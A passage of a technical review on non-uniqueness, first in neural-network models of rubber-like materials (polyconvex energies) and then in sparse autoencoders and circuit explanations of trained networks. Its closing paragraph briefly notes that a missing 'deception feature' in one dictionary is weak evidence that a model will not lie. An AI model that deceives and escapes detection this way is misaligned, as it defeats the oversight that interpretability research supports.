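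Their training also penalises the absolute values of the weights in each direction, so that each direction depends on few inputs. This penalty isn't rotationally invariant, so it can distinguish between directions that fit the function equally well. For x₁² + x₂², the absolute weights add up to 2 along the original axes and to 2.83 along the diagonals, so the penalty selects the original axes. But this choice depends on the coordinates used to record the data. If the dataset had listed u₁ and u₂ instead of x₁ and x₂, the penalty would have selected those.

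### Symmetry and convexity in deformed materials

Models of elastic materials need both kinds of constraint for physical reasons. The deformation gradient F is a 3×3 matrix that maps a short line segment in the undeformed material to the same segment after deformation. The strain energy ψ(F) is the energy the material stores per unit volume, and its derivative with respect to F gives the stress.

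Rotating a deformed body as a whole, or viewing it from another angle, does not change its stored energy, so ψ(QF) = ψ(F) for every rotation Q (excluding reflections here). A material is isotropic if it has no preferred direction. Rotating such a material before deforming it does not change the energy either, so ψ(FQ) = ψ(F). Rubber is roughly isotropic, but wood is not, because it is stiffer along the grain.

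Every deformation consists of a rotation, a stretch along three perpendicular axes, and another rotation. With both symmetries, ψ depends only on the three stretches λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, in any order, so three numbers replace the nine in F. Engineers often use these invariants instead:

I₁ = λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃² and I₂ = λ₁²λ₂² + λ₁²λ₃² + λ₂²λ₃².

I₁ and I₂ both equal 3 in the undeformed material. If the volume can't change, then λ₁λ₂λ₃ = 1, and I₁ and I₂ together determine the energy.

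Convexity in F would contradict the symmetry. The undeformed state, where F is the identity, has zero energy. So does the same body after a half turn, where F has −1, −1 and 1 on its diagonal. The midpoint of these two matrices, with 0, 0 and 1 on its diagonal, crushes the body into a line. A convex energy couldn't be above zero there, but crushing a real body this way should take infinite energy.

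John Ball introduced a weaker condition, polyconvexity, in the 1970s. An energy is polyconvex if it can be written as a convex function of F, its cofactor matrix and its determinant, which describe changes in length, area and volume. The determinant is 1 both before and after the half turn, so the midpoint between the two states in these three quantities also has determinant value 1. The crushed body has determinant 0, so it is not that midpoint, and convexity therefore doesn't limit its energy.

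With suitable growth conditions, polyconvexity guarantees that a loaded body has a shape of least energy. It doesn't guarantee that this shape is unique, and it shouldn't, because a ruler pressed at both ends can bow to either side.

### A network of named terms

Linka and Kuhl (2022), in *A new family of Constitutive Artificial Neural Networks towards automated model discovery*, designed networks whose parts are terms from classical models of materials. Their version for isotropic, incompressible materials adds up eight terms. Four depend on I₁:

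- I₁ − 3
- (I₁ − 3)²
- exp(b(I₁ − 3)) − 1
- exp(b(I₁ − 3)²) − 1

The other four units are the same, with I₂ in place of I₁. The weights can't be negative. No unit combines I₁ with I₂, because the product of two convex functions need not be convex. The network outputs the energy, and the derivative of the energy gives the stress.

Several well-known models are special cases. The neo-Hooke model uses only I₁ − 3, the Mooney–Rivlin model uses I₁ − 3 and I₂ − 3, and the Demiray model uses an exponential of I₁ − 3. The weights therefore correspond to physical quantities such as the shear modulus, which measures resistance to shearing. In the four terms without an exponential, only the product of the two weights affects the output, as in the network f(x) = a·w·x. Linka and Kuhl merge each pair into one weight, which reduces the total from 16 to 12.

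They trained the network on Leslie Treloar's measurements of rubber, published in the 1940s. In uniaxial tension, a strip is pulled lengthwise and its sides are free to contract. Six training runs from different random weights all fitted the uniaxial data well, but they used different terms. One used (I₁ − 3)² and I₂ − 3, and another used I₁ − 3 and two exponentials of I₂.

### Can the data tell two stiffnesses apart?

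The Mooney–Rivlin energy, ψ = C₁(I₁ − 3) + C₂(I₂ − 3), has only two unknown stiffnesses, C₁ and C₂, and shows where this ambiguity comes from. Linka and Kuhl derive the stress for three standard tests, in which λ is the ratio of stretched to original length. Equibiaxial tension stretches a sheet equally in two directions, and pure shear stretches it in one direction while holding its width fixed. The last two columns show how much the stress changes when the material changes from C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 0 to C₁ = 0 and C₂ = 1.

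| Test | Stress | Change at 10% stretch | Change at double length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniaxial tension | 2(λ − λ⁻²)(C₁ + C₂/λ) | −9% | −50% |
| Pure shear, along the stretch | 2(λ − λ⁻³)(C₁ + C₂) | None | None |
| Pure shear, across the stretch | 2(1 − λ⁻²)(C₁ + λ²C₂) | +21% | +300% |
| Equibiaxial tension | 2(λ − λ⁻⁵)(C₁ + λ²C₂) | +21% | +300% |

In pure shear, the stress along the stretch depends only on the sum C₁ + C₂, so measuring that stress alone cannot determine C₁ and C₂ separately. Separating them requires also measuring the force needed to hold the width fixed.

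In uniaxial tension, exact measurements at two different stretches would determine both stiffnesses. The stress is linear in C₁ and C₂, so the squared error is convex in them, and strictly convex if the data include two different stretches. But the error can be almost flat in one direction. Suppose the true material has C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 0, and the data go up to 10 per cent stretch. A model with C₁ = 0 and C₂ = 1.048 predicts the stress to within 4.8 per cent. Measurements with errors of 5 per cent couldn't rule out either model, although the stiffness comes from a different term in each.

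Equibiaxial data distinguish the terms better. Over the same range, the best model with C₁ = 0 has errors of up to 9.5 per cent. Combining the two tests helps more, because C₂ contributes less than C₁ to the stress in one test and more in the other. With C₁ = 0, a single value of C₂ must fit both tests, and the largest error is at least 14 per cent.

Linka and Kuhl found the same pattern with all eight terms. When they trained the network on uniaxial, equibiaxial and pure shear data together, it repeatedly reached the same weights from different starting points. The fit was slightly worse than when they trained it on each test separately. For rubber at 20°C, three terms remained:

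- I₁ − 3, with a shear modulus of 0.237 megapascals
- an exponential of I₁ − 3, with b = 0.0387
- an exponential of I₂ − 3, with b = 0.0022

They conclude that the earlier ambiguity came from insufficient data, not the network. They base this on training runs, not a theorem. If the values of b were fixed, the problem would be convex, but training also adjusts b, which makes it nonconvex.

Only the equibiaxial measurements at large stretches support calling the I₂ term exponential. When b(I₂ − 3) is small, the exponential is almost linear in I₂ − 3, so the term is hard to distinguish from the plain I₂ − 3 of the Mooney–Rivlin model. With b = 0.0022, the term's stiffness rises by only 3 per cent over the range of the uniaxial data and 5 per cent over that of the pure shear data, but by 135 per cent over that of the equibiaxial data, because I₂ reaches about 392 there.

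Each test also covers only a curve in the plane of I₁ and I₂. Pure shear follows the line I₁ = I₂. Uniaxial and equibiaxial tension follow curves on opposite sides of it, and all other incompressible deformations lie between those two curves. A network that could compute any function of I₁ and I₂ could fit all three tests and still differ from run to run in the gaps between the curves. The agreement between runs therefore depends on the short list of allowed terms as well as on the data.

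A sparsity penalty would also select one answer, but not necessarily the right one. When the data barely distinguish the two terms, a penalty on C₁ + C₂ would choose between them based on the test rather than the rubber. At 10 per cent stretch in uniaxial tension, C₂ = 1.1 gives the same stress as C₁ = 1, so the penalty favours the I₁ term. In equibiaxial tension at the same stretch, C₂ = 0.83 matches C₁ = 1, so the penalty favours the I₂ term. In Linka and Kuhl's experiments, most weights went to zero without a sparsity penalty, but different weights did so in each uniaxial run.

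### Approximating every isotropic polyconvex energy

A short list of terms can't represent every material. An input-convex network that takes the invariants as inputs can replace it, provided the energy never decreases as I₁ or I₂ grows. Such a network is polyconvex, but Geuken, Kurzeja and colleagues (2025) point out in *Input convex neural networks* that this design excludes some polyconvex energies. For example, √I₁ is the length of F as a list of nine numbers, so it is convex in F and therefore polyconvex. But it is not convex in I₁, because its values at I₁ = 4, 10 and 16 are 2, 3.16 and 4, and the middle value is greater than 3, the average of the other two. More generally, the design has difficulty with energies that grow in proportion to the stretch instead of its square.

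Geuken and colleagues use an exact criterion that Wiedemann and Peter proved in 2023. It replaces the stretches with signed versions ν₁, ν₂ and ν₃, whose signs may change in pairs. An isotropic energy that is indifferent to the observer's rotation is polyconvex if and only if it is a convex function of seven numbers:

ν₁, ν₂, ν₃, ν₁ν₂, ν₁ν₃, ν₂ν₃ and ν₁ν₂ν₃.

The network feeds these seven numbers to an input-convex network and averages the output over 24 versions of the input, one for each combination of six orderings and four sign patterns. Reordering the seven numbers or changing their signs is a linear operation, so the average is still convex.

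Geuken and colleagues prove that these networks can approximate every such energy as closely as desired on any bounded closed set of deformations where the energy is finite. The proof approximates the convex function of seven numbers and then averages the approximation, as in Yarotsky's first construction. In numerical tests, they report that their networks outperform existing ones on energies with linear growth, on energies that aren't polyconvex, and at computing polyconvex envelopes. The polyconvex envelope of an energy is the largest polyconvex function that nowhere exceeds it.

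Universality again does not determine the network's internal representation. The functions ν₁² + ν₂² + ν₃² and (ν₁ + ν₂ + ν₃)² are both convex, and averaging either over the 24 versions gives I₁ because the products of different stretches cancel. One network could therefore contain a unit that responds to the sum of the stretches while another treats each stretch separately, and both would describe the same material. The weights in such a network no longer have the physical meaning of a shear modulus, so this more general design is less interpretable than the eight-term one.

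### Designs from 2026

*Universal neural network approximation of symmetric polyconvex energies and envelopes* (Gammer, 2026) extends universal approximation to small deformations without requiring isotropy. Here a symmetric strain matrix replaces F. In three dimensions, the energy must be a convex function of this matrix and its cofactor matrix, and must not increase as the cofactor matrix grows.

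An obvious way to enforce this is to restrict the signs of the weights in an input-convex ReLU network, but Gammer proves that this excludes too much. If a network's output is convex and all its direct weights on two inputs x and y are negative or zero, the output satisfies

f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) ≥ f(1, 0) + f(0, 1).

The function max(−x, −y) is convex and never increases with x or y, but it makes the left side of the inequality −1 and the right side 0. The network must therefore be wrong by at least ¼ at one of the four points, however large it is. An unrestricted input-convex network could compute the function as ReLU(y − x) − y, but this gives y a positive weight inside the ReLU. Gammer constructs an energy for which every convex representation violates the inequality, and solves the problem by replacing ReLU with units that output the larger of two numbers.

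Neumeier and Salmon (2026), in *Compression of Polyconvex Envelopes of Isotropic Functions*, relax the constraints to reduce computation. Nonnegative weights make their network convex and monotone, but the training loss only encourages the required symmetry. The network covers only positive stretches and relies on a condition that is sufficient for polyconvexity but not necessary, so in general it gives only a lower bound on the envelope. The approximations were still accurate in their tests on the Saint Venant–Kirchhoff energy, a classical model that isn't polyconvex.

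Some materials have energies that are not polyconvex. Gammer notes that such energies are essential for modelling the fine patterns that form when a material mixes several phases. A network with polyconvexity built in can learn the envelope of such an energy but not the energy itself. With a single strain x, polyconvexity is the same as convexity. For example, the energy (x² − 1)² has two minima, at −1 and 1, with a hump between them. Its envelope is zero between the minima and equals the energy outside them. This envelope is unique, but doubling the height of the hump leaves it unchanged, and infinitely many other energies share it.

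## Sparse autoencoders and circuit explanations of trained networks

Most large networks have neither symmetry nor convexity built in, so anyone interpreting them has to work with the trained weights. The weights determine the hidden vector h for every input, but not how best to describe it. Sparse autoencoders describe hidden vectors as sums of a few features from a long list. Circuit explanations describe the steps by which part of a network performs a task. Either method may produce several incompatible descriptions of the same network.

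### From hidden activities to sparse features

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, with a direction for each concept and only a few concepts present at a time. A sparse autoencoder searches for these directions by approximating each hidden vector as

h ≈ Dz + b.

The columns of the matrix D, called atoms, are directions of length 1, and together they form the dictionary. The vector z, the code, contains the activity of each of K features, where K is usually much larger than the number of neurons. In the standard version, which Dorrell (2026) analyses in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, training minimises the average over inputs of

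‖Dz + b − h‖² + 2λ(z₁ + … + z_K), with every zᵢ ≥ 0.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity. The atoms have fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by lengthening the atoms and shrinking the activities. An encoder, usually one linear map followed by ReLU, computes z from h. The popular TopK version has no penalty and keeps only the k largest activities.

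A plain linear autoencoder has no sparsity or sign constraint. With fewer features than neurons, it finds the subspace that best fits the data but determines its dictionary only up to an invertible map, as Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*. Suppose the hidden vectors are (3, 0) and (0, 2). With dictionary atoms along the axes, the absolute values in each code add up to 3 and 2. Atoms along the two diagonals reconstruct the data equally well, but the codes become (2.12, 2.12) and (1.41, −1.41), and the sums rise to 4.24 and 2.83. A sparsity constraint alone would exclude the diagonal atoms because these sums are larger, and a sign constraint alone would exclude them because one entry is negative.

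The penalty favours the original axes only because the data lie along them. If every hidden vector were a multiple of (1, 1), one diagonal atom would represent (1, 1) with an activity of 1.41, while two atoms along the axes would need a total of 2.

### When sparse codes are unique

Suppose we know the dictionary D and, ignoring b, every hidden vector equals Dz exactly for some code z with at most m active features. If two different codes z and z′ of this kind gave the same vector, then D(z − z′) would be 0. Since z − z′ has at most 2m nonzero entries, the corresponding atoms would be linearly dependent. The spark of D is the smallest number of linearly dependent atoms, so if it is greater than 2m, each hidden vector has only one code with at most m active features.

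For example, the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) have a spark of 3, because any two are independent but all three are not. Codes with one active feature are unique. Codes with two are not:

(2, 1) = 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) = 1·(1, 0) + 1.41·(0.71, 0.71).

A penalty on activity would select the second code, whose activities add up to 2.41 instead of 3, but the objective of a TopK autoencoder with k = 2 doesn't favor either code. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, every continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features on some inputs. Two training runs could therefore produce the same dictionary but detect different features in the same sentence.

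Computing the spark is NP-hard, so people rely on simpler conditions. One guarantees unique codes if μ(2m − 1) < 1, where μ is the largest absolute dot product between two atoms. Wang and colleagues give the condition as μ(m − 1) < 1, which is too weak because the three atoms above satisfy it for m = 2 but don't have unique codes.

Autoencoders of ordinary size can't meet the correct condition. Nelson and colleagues use 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions with 40 active features. By a standard bound, any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions include two with a dot product of at least 0.033 in absolute value, so the condition can guarantee uniqueness for at most 15 active features. The spark may still be large enough for 40, since randomly chosen atoms almost always have the highest possible spark, 769, which allows 384 active features. But a spark condition assumes exact reconstruction, and when atoms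 are close to dependent, a small error in h can change the code completely.

If we have to learn the dictionary too, the features must also occur in enough combinations. A uniqueness theorem in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) requires varied examples of every possible set of active features. With 40 active features out of 4,096, there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ such sets. A theorem by Nelson and colleagues requires far fewer combinations, but the error it allows vanishes only as the reconstruction error does. Neither theorem covers a feature that occurs only with another, as "labrador" occurs only with "dog".

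Standard encoders cause further problems. Because ReLU and TopK allow only positive activations, trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms. An exactly opposite pair gives the dictionary a spark of 2, which fails the condition even for one active feature. A linear map followed by a threshold may also be too simple to find the best code. In one of Nelson and colleagues' tests on artificial data, two runs learned very similar dictionaries, but their encoders' sets of active features overlapped by only 49 per cent. When a search algorithm chose the codes using the same dictionaries, the overlap was 91 per cent.

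### How often training runs agree

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two runs to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both methods gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

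Two autoencoders with 32,768 features each, trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared 42 per cent of their features. Two with 131,072 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. The share of features found in only one run fell slowly as more autoencoders were trained. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a typical run's features appeared in no other run, and the trend suggested that some would never appear in another run, however many were added.

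Many of the unshared features captured real regularities in the activities. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature and then use the description to predict which texts would activate it. Shared features had better descriptions on average, but some features that appeared in only one run also scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Predictions based on its description were right 86.5 per cent of the time, yet its similarity to its partner in the other run was only 0.10. A single dictionary can therefore lack features that are real and easy to interpret.

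Agreement fell as the number of features or active features rose, and it rose with longer training. Autoencoders that penalise activity agreed more than TopK ones. Earlier studies of smaller autoencoders with such a penalty had found that over 90 per cent of features matched. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the nonconvex loss, which has many local optima. In the 2026 version of their paper, they add that TopK may make this worse because it is discontinuous, so a tiny change in h can replace one active feature with another.

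Runs may disagree because several dictionaries are equally good, or because training fails to reach a single best one. The effect of longer training suggests that incomplete optimisation explains some of the disagreement. In either case, a researcher who trains one autoencoder can't assume that another run would give the same features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activities, not as a complete list of what the network uses.

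### Keeping features close to the data

An ordinary autoencoder can place its atoms anywhere. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires each atom to lie in the convex hull of the hidden vectors, which makes it a weighted average of them. Because the data contain hundreds of millions of vectors, the method uses 32,000 cluster centres instead. A relaxed version lets atoms move a short distance outside the hull of these centres.

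They measure stability as the average cosine similarity between two runs' atoms after the best reordering. These are the results for DINOv2, an image model, with 2,000 features:

| Method | Stability | Variance explained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 0.542 | 89.5 |
| Autoencoder with a penalty on activity | 0.710 | 83.9 |
| Convex nonnegative matrix factorisation | 0.933 | 55.5 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.927 | 89.3 |

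The relaxed version is almost as stable as the classical factorisation and reconstructs the data almost as well as TopK. Fel and colleagues also used collages of four objects to test whether individual features matched known objects. On average, the best feature for each kind of object detected it with 95 to 96 per cent accuracy for archetypal autoencoders and 81 to 83 per cent for TopK.

Many dictionaries fit inside the convex hull, so the constraint alone does not make the atoms unique. Some of the stability may also come from a shared starting point. In the published pseudocode, the centres are fixed and each atom starts at a particular centre, so runs that use the same centres begin with the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose learned that the autoencoders in a public collection for Gemma 2 all used the same random seed, which probably helped another team match features between layers.

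### Putting features in order

Wang and colleagues train an autoencoder to reconstruct h from only its first ℓ features, with ℓ chosen at random. Features that reduce the reconstruction error most then tend to come first. Matryoshka autoencoders, an earlier design, do this for a few group sizes, so features within a group remain interchangeable.

Wang and colleagues' theorem assumes exact sparse data and a spark greater than 2m, and concludes that training recovers the true features in order of how often they occur. This order can be wrong because the loss also depends on how large the activities are. Suppose two inputs are (1, 0) and a third is (0, 10). Keeping only the more frequent first feature leaves a squared error of 100, while keeping only the second leaves 2, so the loss puts the rarer feature first.

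The method still helped on artificial data with 100 true atoms in 80 dimensions. Average similarity to the true atoms rose from 0.48 for an ordinary autoencoder to 0.81, and similarity between runs rose from 0.57 to 0.66. On Gemma-2 2B, separate runs with 4,096 features put matching features in a similar order, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8. The earliest features were more stable than in Matryoshka autoencoders, but average stability over the whole dictionary was lower.

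### An autoencoder designed to be identifiable

Nelson and colleagues change the TopK design in three ways. They allow negative activities, so one atom can represent both a direction and its opposite. They penalise dictionaries in which atoms that are likely to be active together are far from perpendicular. Finally, they replace the one-step encoder with one that refines its code five times.

In the table, the first number in each cell is the average similarity between two runs' atoms. The second is the overlap between the sets of features the two runs activate on the same input, where 1 means the sets are identical.

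| Design | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61, 0.11 | 0.81, 0.40 | 0.84, 0.52 |
| With negative activities | 0.94, 0.49 | 0.87, 0.63 | 0.86, 0.52 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.93, 0.49 | 0.86, 0.53 | 0.85, 0.59 |
| With all three changes | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.80, 0.38 | 0.81, 0.36 |

On artificial data, the full design gave almost identical results in every run. The test favoured this design because the true features could be positive or negative. An autoencoder restricted to positive activities would have needed two atoms for each feature, twice as many as it had room for.

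On real networks, the full design was the least stable, although it had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues attribute this instability to the difficulty of training it. Allowing negative activities did improve agreement on Pythia. This is compatible with the earlier results on nonnegative neurons, where nonnegativity helped by excluding rotations, because the limit on active features in a TopK autoencoder already excludes many rotations.

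### What an optimal dictionary can contain

Even if different runs found the same features, those features might not reflect how the network works, because the autoencoder's objective could distort them the same way every time. To study this distortion, Dorrell derives a condition that optimal features must satisfy. The condition comes from checking whether adding a small mixture of the other features' activities to one feature could lower the total loss while keeping every activity nonnegative.

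A feature's relative activity is its activity divided by its average activity over all inputs. We write θ for the angle between the atoms of features d and e. If every feature is off for some input, then in an optimal dictionary 1 − cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest relative activity of e on the inputs where d is off. For a fixed d, the vector of 1 − cos θ values for every feature e, including d itself, must lie in the convex hull of the vectors of relative activities on those inputs.

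| How the features occur | Relative activity of e while d is off | Angles allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, each at most half the time | From 0 to at least 2 | Any |
| Never both off | Always above 0 | Not too small |
| e only when d is also active | Always 0 | Only 0 degrees |

Two features can be strongly correlated as long as each still covers a wide range while the other is off. The range of combinations matters more than independence, as in the energy-efficient codes with nonnegative neurons.

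The bottom row excludes every hierarchy. Suppose the network represents "dog" by the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for labradors, so a poodle gives (1, 0) and a labrador gives (1, 1). A dictionary with these two directions has a total activity of 2 for a labrador. Replacing (0, 1) with (0.71, 0.71) reduces this to 1.41 without changing the reconstruction, but the "dog" feature is then active for poodles and not for labradors. Researchers call this feature absorption. In one reported example, a feature for words starting with S is inactive for the word "short".

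With more features available, each breed can have its own, and the general "dog" feature disappears, which is called feature splitting. In this example the network does represent dogs in general, but the autoencoder's objective removed that feature from the dictionary, so a researcher who found only breeds might wrongly conclude that the network has no such representation.

Dorrell derives a similar condition for what the autoencoder leaves unexplained. If a dictionary has a "dog" feature but none for labradors, the optimal "dog" atom must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular in the network. The atom's activity still looks like that of a general "dog" feature.

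### A convex problem with an unhelpful answer

Very wide autoencoders show the end result of feature splitting. Dorrell proves that their solutions match, apart from the scale of the atoms and activities, those of a problem that depends on the features only through their similarity matrix Q. This problem is convex if there are enough features, as with other networks.

One global optimum gives every input its own atom. If an input activates two atoms in different directions, a single atom pointing along their sum can give the same reconstruction with less total activity, because one side of a triangle is shorter than the other two together. Inputs can share an atom only if they lie in the same direction from the bias b. As λ approaches 0, the best b is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. For larger λ, inputs within λ of b activate no atoms.

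Dorrell trained an autoencoder with 30 features on points arranged in a cross, and only four features were active, one for each arm. Hidden vectors from a language model point in far more directions, so the optimal dictionary for them has nearly one feature per training input. Interpretable features therefore require a narrow autoencoder, and limiting the width makes the problem nonconvex again.

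One-dimensional data can lie in only two directions from the median. If more than half of the values equal the minimum, the median is also the minimum, and one feature is enough. Otherwise the optimum uses two features with opposite atoms, like the ON and OFF neurons of the retina. This agrees with an earlier finding that autoencoders for Gemma 2 contained opposite pairs of features, each active on 10 to 50 per cent of inputs.

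### Near and distant datasets

Dorrell tested the condition on an autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, trained on web text. None of the about 14 million ordered pairs of the 3,700 sufficiently active features violated it, and neither did any of the larger sets sampled. English Wikipedia also produced no violating pairs, but French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and computer code did. Violations also increased when the autoencoder was given activities from layers further from layer 8.

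Most violations were hierarchies absent from the training data. In French text, for example, a feature for French loan words was active whenever a grammatical feature for "as" or "like" was. Checking the condition can therefore reveal that a dictionary no longer suits the data. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, so passing does not establish whether the dictionary is unique, and two dictionaries that share only a third of their features could both pass.

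### Evidence for atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that a true list of features exists. They assume that every hidden vector is exactly a sum of at most K of M "atomic" features, in a dictionary where different sparse codes give clearly different vectors. If the inputs are varied enough, no other dictionary of the same kind describes the hidden vectors exactly with fewer active features. Any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K active features for some input.

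This doesn't contradict the catalogue of inputs in the wide limit. The theorem requires that, for each set of K features, the activities don't all lie in finitely many smaller subspaces. A finite dataset never meets this requirement if K is at least 2, since finitely many points always lie on finitely many lines.

A second theorem concerns autoencoders too small to include every atomic feature. It guarantees that a near-optimal dictionary of size m contains every feature that occurs often enough compared with the combined frequency of all features after the m most common. Small autoencoders should therefore find common features, and larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors, with autoencoders of 512 to 131,072 features:

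- About 70 per cent of the atoms in autoencoders with 4,096 features had a match in every larger autoencoder.
- Autoencoders trained on different datasets shared 26 to 59 per cent of their atoms. For principal component analysis, a method without sparsity, the figure was at most 15 per cent.
- For places, species and the first letters of words, the largest two sizes were best on average at recovering both general and specific categories.

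Some general features, such as the one for words beginning with "a" in one of the models, disappeared in medium-sized autoencoders and returned in larger ones. This stopped happening when the smaller autoencoders could use as many active features as the largest, which suggests that too strict a limit on active features causes much of the splitting. Dorrell's analysis predicts endless splitting because it penalizes every unit of activity, while the TopK autoencoders in these tests had no penalty for using all k features. They also had at most 131,072 features for 90 million texts, so they were far from the wide limit.

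The 70 per cent figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 30 and 42 per cent, because it comes from different models and a looser test that compares only the decoders' atoms. Both studies found that rare features were less likely to match, as the theory predicts. But Paulo and Belrose also found many unmatched features that were active more often than the typical shared one, which the theory doesn't obviously explain. Matches between autoencoders are only indirect evidence for atomic features, because autoencoders with the same objective may share the distortions it causes.

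### Many circuits for one function

Features are only part of a mechanistic explanation, which must also specify an algorithm and where the network carries it out. The incompatible explanations that Méloux and colleagues found for their small XOR network could differ in the algorithm or in its location. A network can compute XOR in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both A and B" or "A without B, or B without A". These algorithms have different intermediate steps, so they imply different computations in the hidden units.

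Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits, which are parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85 with perfect accuracy. They then searched for ways to label each circuit's units as logic gates that fit the units' activities, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm. They tested two of 56 formulas for XOR by hand. The test replaces the activities that supposedly encode an intermediate step with those from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 placements within the network.

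As the width of the hidden layers rose from two units to five, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement of an algorithm. The true counts are higher, because Méloux and colleagues left out the larger circuits and any label that applied to several units together.

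XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so there are few chances to detect a wrong explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. But a network trained on a richer task, distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones, still had 3,209 valid circuits in its final few layers alone. Nobody can list every circuit in a large language model, so we don't know how these numbers scale.

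Choosing the simplest explanation also left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving any part out.

### If prediction and control are enough

People who ask only for prediction and control, not uniqueness, can cite physicists' use of both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of mechanics, which describe the same motion in different terms. Results for sparse autoencoders also give this view some support. On a standard set of tests for Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues found that the unstable TopK design was slightly better than their more stable designs at recovering known concepts, and clearly better at removing misleading associations from a classifier.

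The analogy with physics is limited because the two forms of mechanics make the same predictions in every case, whereas two circuits that agree on the tested inputs may disagree on others or after a new intervention. Méloux and colleagues also describe a dispute over interventions that may activate pathways the network doesn't normally use. The output can then change as predicted even though the explanation misdescribes how the network usually produces it. Defenders of the method replied that it still predicts and controls behaviour.

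Accepting that standard also means giving up conclusions about what a network lacks. A feature that reliably changes a model's answers is useful even if another training run would not find it. But some researchers hope to list every feature of a model and use the list to check, for example, that the model will never lie. If separate runs find different interpretable features, the absence of a deception feature from one dictionary is weak evidence that the model has none.
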